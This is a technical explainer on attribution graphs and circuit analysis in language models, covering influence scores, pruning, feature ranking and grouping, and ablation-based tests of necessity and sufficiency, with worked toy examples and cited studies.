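Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph has only two tokens, three features, two error nodes and one output. The numbers are invented.

| Target | Incoming arrows | Total | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | "Dallas" 4, error 1 | 5 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| say a capital | "capital" 3 | 3 | 1 |
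| say Austin | Texas 3, say a capital 2, error 1 | 6 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| output "Austin" | say Austin 6, Texas 2 | 8 | 0.75, 0.25 |

The totals are the inputs before the threshold is applied. The last column shows each node's arrows normalised to add up to 1, so that nodes on different scales can be compared.

A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all its paths. "Say Austin" has one path to the output, with a strength of 0.75. Texas has a direct path of 0.25 and another through "say Austin" of 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375, for a total of 0.625. "Say a capital" has an influence of 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.25. The same calculation one step further back gives 0.5 for the token "Dallas", 0.25 for the token "capital" and 0.125 for each error node.

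For a large graph, the software does the same with matrices. If *A* now stands for the table of normalised shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then *A*² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, *A*³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because the arrows never form a loop. In the example, the longest path has three steps, so *A*⁴ is zero. If there are several outputs, the software averages the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

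In this small graph, the influence of Texas is the share of the output's total that is lost when Texas is removed. Removing it takes away its direct contribution of 2 and reduces the input to "say Austin" from 6 to 3. The output's total falls from 8 to 3, so the influence of Texas is 62.5%. This works because every arrow is positive and I have assumed that "say Austin" stays above its threshold.

 

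Influence doesn't perfectly predict the effect of ablating a feature in a real model, because other features can fall below their thresholds and other parts of the model can compensate. Ameisen and colleagues still found that it predicts the effect better than the feature's activation or its direct arrow does.

One path can pass through several features, so adding up their influences doesn't give their share of the behaviour. The influences of the three features, for example, add up to 1.625.

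### Two scores for what the graph explains

Error nodes limit how far back a researcher can trace, and two scores measure how serious this is. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at tokens rather than error nodes. In the example, the tokens contribute 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the error nodes contribute 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.75.

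The graph completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. As Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) define it, it is the share of inputs that does not come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1:

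$$\frac{1(1) + 0.75\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right) + 0.625(0.8) + 0.25(1)}{1 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.25} = \frac{2.375}{2.625} \approx 0.90$$

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit to a node whose inputs are mostly explained, even if those inputs depend on errors further back. The replacement score falls with every error along a path.

This makes a large difference on long paths. On the prompt where Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37, the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Rough arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in replacement scores. If each step keeps 80% of the explained influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 60%. If each step keeps 78%, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 40%. (Those average path lengths come from a different prompt, so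 the close agreement may be partly luck.)

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) also found that the two scores differed in how much they fell. It used a standard editing method to change a fact in a model's weights, then traced the edited model with the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. A researcher who looked only at completeness could have missed that the transcoder no longer fitted the model on prompts about the edited fact. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score.

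A more accurate transcoder does not always produce a better graph. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 reduced reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. They suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Training the transcoders further to match the model's final output brought the outputs closer together but did not improve the score either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the autoencoder with the best scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than its closest rival (0.167 against 0.162). Both scores also rose with conversation length, for unclear reasons, so comparing graphs of similar prompts is safer.

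Some researchers call these scores measures of sufficiency, which can lead readers to confuse them with the ablation tests. Both scores come from summing edge weights in the local replacement model, without intervening on the original model. A graph completeness score near 1 means that error nodes supply little of the input. Circuit completeness is a different quantity, which has an ideal value of 0 and requires an ablation to measure.

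### Pruning

To make the graph readable, the software removes the weakest nodes and then the weakest arrows. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. Then it recomputes the influences and scores each remaining arrow by multiplying the arrow's share of its target node's input by that node's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring arrows until they account for 98% of the total score. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and arrows by a factor of about 500.

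To see what this costs, they recalculate the two scores with every pruned node counted as an error. One acronym prompt gave these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts remove more nodes and reduce the score less than later ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces the score by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 nodes and reduces the score by 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand as a compromise, and they describe it as arbitrary.

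Pruning can also change the apparent explanation. In the invented Dallas graph, "say Austin", Texas and the token "Dallas" together hold 71% of the influence, and adding either of the next-ranked nodes, "say a capital" or the token "capital", would take the total past the 80% threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' published procedure stops short of the threshold, so it keeps only these three nodes and the output. The pruned graph shows a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and omits the word "capital", which is the reason for naming a capital at all. The replacement score falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and the completeness score from about 0.90 to 0.79. A reader can tell from these drops that something is missing, but not what it is.

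Settings vary between published graphs, so a reader needs to know them to compare the graphs' sizes. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists defaults of 0.80 for nodes and 0.98 for arrows. Hanna and colleagues use 0.95 for arrows in one example, and Birardi and Paulo used 0.85.

A graph can also be made smaller by training the transcoder to use fewer features, rather than by pruning more. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two methods and found that, for a given graph size, relying entirely on either one gave worse replacement scores. They recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

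### What absolute values hide

An arrow's weight is negative when one feature inhibits another. The software usually calculates influence from the absolute values of the weights, so an inhibiting arrow counts as much as an equally strong supporting one. A node's influence therefore measures how much the node affected the output, but not whether the effect was positive or negative.

Suppose the direct arrow from Texas to the output in the invented graph were −2 instead of 2. Texas would then support "Austin" through "say Austin" and oppose it directly. The absolute values would be the same, so Texas's influence would still be 0.625, and the ranking and both scores would not change. With the signs restored, however, the two paths would sum to 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. Removing Texas would lower the output's total only from 4 to 3, compared with 8 to 3 in the original graph.

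Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative arrows to zero as an alternative. In this example, that gives Texas an influence of 0.5, as though it had no direct effect on the output. This shows support for the answer more clearly but omits the inhibition.

The arrows in the finished graph still have their signs, so a researcher can check whether a highly ranked feature promotes or suppresses the answer. The graph shows only active features, so this check isn't possible for a feature that inhibition has switched off completely.

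### Ranking the features

Birardi and Paulo report that pruned graphs for short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B usually still have between 600 and 5,000 features. The simplest way to get a small set is to rank the features by some score and keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, compared five ranking methods on cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B. One of their two tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The other was to complete the documentation of a piece of code. The methods ranked features by:

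- activation size, which ignores what a feature affects;
- single-feature patching, which replaces one feature's activity at a time and measures the change in the output;
- RelP, adapted to cross-layer transcoders;
- feature attribution patching (FAP), which multiplies the change in a feature's activity between the original and a corrupted prompt by the rate at which the measure responds to what the feature writes, and adds this up over the layers it writes to;
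- FAP-Synergy, which starts from FAP and then reconsiders features near the cut-off.

Chen and colleagues kept the same number of features per prompt for each method and ran the replacement model with only those. They measured how far its prediction for the next token was from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. These are the averages for indirect object identification:

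| Ranking method | Llama, 50 features | Llama, 200 | Gemma, 50 features | Gemma, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Single-feature patching | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Ranking by activation size did worst throughout, so a strongly active feature is not necessarily an important one. The three gradient-based methods were nearly equal at 200 features and practically the same from 400 upwards. Results often varied around these averages by about half the average, which makes the smaller differences at 50 features hard to interpret.

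Single-feature patching was competitive at 50 features, and slightly ahead on Gemma, but it hardly improved with more. Chen and colleagues found that replacing one feature often had no effect. On average, only about 185 features on Gemma and 255 on Llama had a nonzero effect. The rest tied at zero, so once the method had selected every feature with a measurable effect, it chose among the others at random.

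They attribute the zeros to redundancy and compensation. If two features provide the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would change the output. Limited numerical precision could also contribute, since very small changes can be rounded to zero. Gradient methods avoid the ties because they estimate how the output would respond to a slight change in each feature, and this estimate can be above zero even when removing the whole feature would have no visible effect. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a feature is necessary.

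FAP-Synergy tries to take account of features that work together. For a feature *b* near the cut-off and a feature *c* already in the set, it compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

*M* is the amount of the behaviour that the features restore. Positive synergy means that two features restore more together than separately, and negative synergy suggests that they overlap. The method tests each borderline feature with eight partners and raises its rank if the typical synergy is positive. On Llama, this kept a feature for tokens beginning with J that FAP alone would have dropped. Its synergy was about +0.16 with a feature for given names and about −0.38 with one for the name "Jacob", which probably provides much of the same information.

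The advantage was greatest for small sets. FAP-Synergy with 50 features matched FAP with 75 on both models, so a third fewer features need labelling. Smaller sets were also easier to label. The clarity score measures whether a language model can write text that activates a feature when given only the feature's description. On the code task with Llama, the methods tested had average clarity scores of 0.71 to 0.77 with 50 features and 0.60 to 0.64 with 100.

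None of these sets came close to preserving the whole behaviour. Chen and colleagues also measured circuit faithfulness, for which 1 is ideal. FAP-Synergy reached 0.30 on Llama and 0.34 on Gemma with 50 features, and 0.43 and 0.55 with 200. Matching the KL divergence that FAP achieved with 100 features took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features, so the ranking clearly finds features that matter. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, so this result doesn't show that 100 features are enough to preserve the behaviour.

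How features rank also depends on how their influence is measured. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet written. Features for the coming noun carried only a small share of the influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest went through features that detect that an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an". Ranking features by their influence on a single logit would favour these general features, even if the question is why the model chose "an" over "a".

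### Grouping features by hand

Researchers who want a readable explanation usually group features into supernodes instead of cutting the list at a fixed number. They read examples of text that activates each feature, look at the tokens it promotes and the nodes it connects to, and group features that play the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Opposing effects on a later node would partly cancel out in the combined arrow.

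A feature in a supernode can have more than one meaning. The Michael Jordan supernode in the basketball graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues kept it because only its response to Jordan matters on that prompt.

To draw an arrow from one supernode *S* to another, *T*, they average over the members of *T*:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

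*A′* is the strength of an arrow between individual nodes, and *f* is the fraction of a member's input that comes from outside its own group. A member that gets nearly all its input from other members of the group therefore gets little weight. Without this weighting, a group with a long internal chain would seem to depend less on outside causes than it does.

Grouping takes time and depends on correct labels. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that it takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found they had mislabelled many features even for addition, where they could later check every feature against all the two-digit sums. For example, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect such errors to be more common with less orderly subjects, such as refusals.

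They also chose not to measure whether their hand-made diagrams were sufficient, because they had left out necessary features that they considered uninteresting. A supernode diagram is therefore meant to show only the part of the mechanism they found interesting, and its features may not be enough to produce the answer on their own.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping with fixed rules. Their method, probe prompting, tests each feature on a few new prompts to find out what its activity on the original prompt meant. It has four steps:

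1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, with a similar sentence structure.
2. The software measures where and how strongly each feature is active on every probe, and summarises the results in a few numbers.
3. Fixed thresholds on these numbers assign the feature to one of four roles.
4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The method leaves out features whose role or name is too inconsistent across the probes.

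Features in two of the roles respond to content words, either one particular word or a small family of related ones. A "relationship" feature's activity is spread more widely across the prompt. A "say X" feature is most active on function words such as "is" or "the", just before the word it promotes, and must be in layer 7 or later.

One feature on the Dallas prompt shows why the probes help. On the original prompt it is most active on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. But it is also active on "the" and "as" in the probes, and most strongly just before the word "capital", so its label is "say capital".

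The graph for this prompt on Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features after selection by influence. The automatic method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes, which gave a graph completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public hand-made version has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version explains more, but it uses about 22 times as many features, so the scores alone don't show that its grouping is better. The two groupings worked about equally well when Birardi and Paulo used them to change the model's answer.

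Fixed rules make the grouping repeatable, and a researcher can trace every assignment to a particular threshold. The rules still depend on human judgement, because Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few trial graphs. They did not systematically test how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds. They tested the method only on English prompts that require two steps of factual recall, and its list of function words does not transfer well to French.

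A researcher with a narrower hypothesis can use a simpler rule. For the choice between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen selected every feature that was active on the last token and either promoted the upcoming noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. This rule found much the same features as a manual search. It doesn't depend on how a feature affects the choice of article, so ablating the selected features can still show that they don't matter.

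## What necessity and sufficiency mean for a set of features

After ranking or grouping features, researchers hypothesise that a small set of them produces the behaviour. To test whether the set is necessary, they ablate it and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test whether it is sufficient, they ablate everything else under test and see whether the behaviour survives.

### The two scores

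The usual formulas come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Let *M* be all the units under test, *C* the chosen set, and *M* ∖ *C* the rest. Then *m*(*C*) is the measure's average value when only the units in *C* work normally, and *m*(∅) is its average value with every unit in *M* ablated.

$$\text{circuit faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

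$$\text{circuit completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The completeness of a set is the faithfulness of everything outside it. A set that is both sufficient and necessary has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Both formulas subtract *m*(∅) because some of the behaviour may remain in the fully ablated model. Replacing units with their averages removes information about the particular sentence but leaves information about the task. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 in the fully ablated one and 3 with only the chosen set working. Then the faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Dividing 3 by 5 would give 0.6 and credit the set with behaviour that doesn't depend on it.

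A set can score above 1 if it leaves out features that work against the answer, and below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated model, so the scores are not true percentages. They also depend on which parts of the model the researcher leaves intact. Arora and colleagues left the attention heads intact when they tested neurons. Marks and colleagues ignored the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

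### Four meanings of "completeness"

The word has at least three other technical uses in this field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses it for a stricter ablation test.

| Term | What it describes | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | the behaviour left after ablating the set | 0 |
| Graph completeness score | the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens | 1 |
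| Completeness of an attribution method | whether the scores at each layer add up to the same total | it holds |
| Completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense | whether the set and the model stay alike when both lose the same parts | a difference of 0 |

A completeness of 0.9 is therefore good for a graph but very bad for a circuit. Completeness can also refer to a property of attribution methods, which RelP gets from its half rule. It means that the attributions add up to the quantity being explained, but a method with this property can still rank the wrong features first.

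### Three ways for two features to combine

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. The measure is 4 when both work and 0 when neither does. These invented cases differ only in what each feature can do alone:

| How they combine | A alone | B alone | Faithfulness of {A} | Completeness of {A} | Verdict on {A} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | sufficient, not necessary |
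| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | partly both |

If either of two features, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who tests only sufficiency gets a perfect score for A and may never notice B. Testing only necessity can mislead when the behaviour needs both features, because it disappears when A is removed and the researcher may wrongly conclude that A produces it alone.

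If contributions were additive, faithfulness and completeness would always sum to 1, and only then could one test replace the other. A sum above 1 suggests that the set and the rest of the model duplicate each other's function, and a sum below 1 suggests that they depend on each other. A sum of exactly 1 is weaker evidence of additivity, because duplication in one place can cancel out dependence in another.

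The full set {A, B} scores 1 and 0 in all three cases, so a perfect result doesn't show how the features combine or whether each one is necessary. When either feature is enough, {A, B} is a necessary set, but neither A nor B is necessary by itself.

In logic, if *x* is necessary for *y*, then *y* is sufficient for *x*, but Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this doesn't carry over to causes. They use definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the two questions start from different situations. Suppose Alice took an aspirin and has no headache. The aspirin was necessary if she would still have the headache without it. To judge whether an aspirin is sufficient, we imagine Alice with a headache and no aspirin, and consider whether taking one would cure her. The circuit tests differ in the same way, because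 the necessity test removes the set from a working model and the sufficiency test restores it to an ablated one.

### Idle members

A set can pass both tests and still contain features that have no effect on the behaviour. If D is such a feature, {A, B, D} scores as well as {A, B}. The entire model also scores perfectly on both tests, but this doesn't show which features produce the behaviour. Researchers therefore also want the set to be minimal.

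Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. Their toy circuit has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- *v*₁ copies *x*₂.
- *v*₂ and *v*₃ both copy *x*₁.
- *v*₄ and *v*₅ both compute the exclusive-or of the inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.
- *v*₆ is always 0.

The output is the exclusive-or of all six parts. Identical values cancel under this operation, so the output is just *x*₂.

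| Grade | Condition, for a set that reproduces the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular member breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single member breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of members breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller set works | *v*₁ |

Checking features one at a time can miss features that can be removed together. In the set *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, removing *v*₂ alone breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels *v*₃, but the circuit still works if both *v*₂ and *v*₃ are removed. A method that prunes one feature at a time can stop at such a set without finding the smaller one.

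Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of pruning reaches a subset-minimal set if adding parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The toy circuit violates this condition because *v*₁ is sufficient alone but not together with *v*₂. Language models can violate it too. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that consistently make the correct answer less likely, so adding parts to a circuit can worsen its score.

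### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

A set of features can have perfect scores for faithfulness and circuit completeness and still miss part of the mechanism. Suppose the behaviour needs B and either A or D. The set {A, B} is sufficient, so its faithfulness is 1, and ablating it removes the behaviour, so its completeness score is 0. Both scores are perfect, but the set omits D, which can replace A.

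Wang and colleagues designed a test that catches such cases. Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the Mary and John task. They write *F* for the average logit difference between the two names, which is 3.56 in the full model. For every subset *K* of the circuit, they require this difference to be small:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

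They remove the same heads, *K*, from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether the two still perform alike. If *K* is empty, this compares the circuit with the intact model, which is the sufficiency test. If *K* is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with everything outside the circuit, which is the necessity test. Removing only some of the circuit's heads exposes hidden substitutes. In the example, removing A leaves the set with only B and a score of 0, while the model still has B and D and scores 4.

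Their minimality test also uses subsets. For each member *v*, there must be some *K* among the other members for which this difference is large:

$$\left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

This keeps redundant features from being mistaken for irrelevant ones. If either A or B alone is enough, removing A from {A, B} changes nothing, but removing A once B is gone lowers the measure from 4 to 0. An irrelevant feature makes no difference for any *K*.

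A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole families of similar heads gave small differences. A search that built *K* one head at a time to maximize the difference found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score, so the circuit failed the completeness test. It did better on minimality, although some heads contributed only about 1% of the full score.

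The test was still useful for comparing circuits. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads, which take over when the usual ones fail. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. The targeted search, however, found similarly large differences for both circuits.

### The cost of finding the smallest set

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that in general there is unlikely to be an efficient alternative to checking every subset. Their results are for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. Deciding whether there is a set of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the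 worst case. Requiring the set to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still. Finding a small set whose ablation changes the output on one input is also NP-complete.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, so settling for a set that is nearly the smallest doesn't help, and neither does restricting the problem to shallow networks. These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't.

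A quasi-minimal set is much easier to find. If features are removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal must break the behaviour, because it is present with all the features and absent with none. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million features. The features left just before that removal form a sufficient set. It needs the feature that is removed next, but may not need the others. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automated methods succeed largely because they find sets of this kind, which would explain why the circuits they produce often contain unnecessary parts.

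Exhaustive testing is also possible once the set is small. Eight supernodes have only 256 subsets, so a researcher could run every comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues had to sample them. But testing whole supernodes does not reveal idle features inside them.

Necessary sets also put a lower limit on the size of a sufficient set. This again assumes that adding features never breaks a sufficient set. Every sufficient set must then share at least one member with every necessary set, since otherwise ablating the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact and the behaviour would survive. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set that overlaps every necessary set is also the smallest sufficient set. For example, if five features are each necessary on their own, no sufficient set can have fewer than five members.

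### Redundant causes

The case where either feature is enough is an old problem in philosophy. David Hume proposed, and David Lewis later developed, the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ablation tests rely on this idea. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so the test implies that neither rock broke it.

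Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of preemption. Mueller thinks preempted causes are easier to find, because researchers can ablate the parts they already know and see which others begin to matter. With overdetermination, it isn't clear where to start looking.

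Neural networks work in degrees, so ablating any one cause should have some effect, but that effect can be small if the causes' combined effect levels off. Suppose the behaviour measures 4 with features A and B both active, and 3.8 with either alone. Ablating one of them reduces the behaviour by only 5%. A researcher who keeps only features whose ablation reduces it by at least 10% would discard both, even though nothing else produces the behaviour.

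How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of multiple causes usually add up, which makes each cause detectable. But engineers can often remove parts of a network without much loss, and Chen, He and Mesgarani found that patching a single transcoder feature often changed nothing. Both observations are consistent with redundancy, but also with preemption and with features that don't matter. Mueller's stronger argument is that if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

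Mueller recommends both ablating a feature where it is active and injecting it where it is not. This would find A and B in all three of the invented cases, but it can still fail when redundancy and dependence occur together. If the behaviour requires either both A and B or both D and E, then neither ablating any one of the four nor restoring any one of them to an ablated model changes anything, so only tests on combinations would find them.

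A similar problem arises along a graph's paths, because a feature can be necessary for a later feature, and that later feature for the output, without the first being necessary for the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Mueller would keep such early features in the explanation because they show how the important intermediate steps arise. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem and to preemption by testing whole paths instead of single components.

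Because of redundancy, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a weaker test than necessity. They write that necessity "can be a somewhat restrictive notion", because a mechanism may matter without being strictly necessary, especially when several work in parallel. Their test is whether changing a feature affects both other features and the output as the graph predicts.

This seems right about Suzy's rock, which did hit the bottle. But it could also be used to defend any feature that fails an ablation test. A researcher who explains the failure by redundancy should be able to identify the substitute, or at least show that the feature has an effect once other candidates are ablated.

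### What every verdict depends on

A set of features is necessary or sufficient only for particular prompts, a particular measure and a particular ablation value. Changing any of these can reverse the result.

- **Prompts.** *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a small GPT-2 circuit found on prompts that name two people. Its faithfulness was already poor on those prompts, at 0.07, and fell to −0.62 on prompts that name three.
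- **Measure.** A set can be necessary for a high basketball logit and irrelevant to the difference between the basketball and football logits.
- **Ablation value.** Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small image models by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages. When they allowed those values to vary over a continuous range, only 33% to 63% of the circuits were certain to stay close to the model's output.

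For example, the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement are sufficient only relative to four sentence templates, one logit difference and ablation to average values.

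## Testing necessity by switching features off

A necessity test has to run on the original model, because running it on the replacement model would mostly repeat what the graph already shows. It has five steps:

1. Fix the features, the prompts and the measure before seeing any results.
2. Choose the value that will replace each feature's activity.
3. Choose the layers at which to make the change.
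4. Run the original model with the change in place.
5. Record the measure, along with the activity of the later features that the graph connects to the set.

Measuring the later features matters because an output can fall for reasons the graph doesn't show. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" supports "DAG" partly through the "say DA_" features. If suppressing "Analytics" lowered the output but left "say DA_" unchanged, the "Analytics" features would look necessary, but the graph would be wrong about how they support "DAG".

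In the *circuit-tracer* library, four numbers specify an intervention: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new value. Hanna and colleagues give the example (8, 3, 3829, 5.0), which sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to an activation of 5 at position 3. The library then returns the resulting logits and transcoder feature activations.

The intervention changes only what the feature itself writes. If its activation goes from *a* to *a′*, the output **y** of an MLP layer becomes

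$$\mathbf{y}' = \mathbf{y} + (a' - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

where **d** is the vector that the feature writes to that layer. Everything else in the MLP output stays, including the part that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

### What to put in a feature's place

Researchers use five main kinds of replacement value:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything the unit carries | the unit may never be 0 in normal use |
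| Mean | the unit's average over a set of prompts | whatever varies between those prompts | the average may match no real input |
| Resample | the unit's value on another prompt, chosen at random | whatever varies between those prompts | it brings in information about the other prompt |
| Counterfactual | the unit's value on a near copy of the prompt with the crucial detail changed | the changed detail | good near copies can be hard to write |
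| Optimal | the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to normal on average | whatever varies between the prompts | someone has to train the constant for each set |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a researcher replaces an attention head's output on a prompt about Mary and John with its output on a prompt about Gary and Nora. The model loses the information the head carried about Mary, but it may also start to behave as though Gary were in the original prompt. Only the harm from deletion is evidence that the model needed the head.

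Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing to a minimum. It holds the unit at the constant

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on prompt *x*, *M*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) is its output with the unit held at *a*, and *L* measures the distance between them. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes all the information the unit carried about the prompt. Optimal ablation does the least damage of all such replacements, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

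Li and Janson found that this further damage was large when they ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary and John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

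Zero is probably a better replacement value for transcoder features than for attention heads. A feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for it, whereas a head's output is almost never zero. Setting many features to zero at once could still put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

Optimal and mean ablation also need a family of prompts, while an attribution graph describes only one. On a single prompt, the best constant and the average both equal the feature's original value, so neither method would change anything. The answers in the family also have to vary, because if every answer is "basketball", the trained constant can promote "basketball" itself. With a varied family, optimal ablation uses the constants that harm performance least, so if performance still drops, that is strong evidence that the set of features is necessary.

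### How far these choices move the score

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in their original test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated that test with other reasonable settings. Some gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. These tests ablated everything outside the circuit, so they measured sufficiency, but a necessity test involves the same choices:

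- Ablating single connections between components instead of whole components raised the score. The median was well above 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered the score.
- Computing the average values from more prompts raised it.

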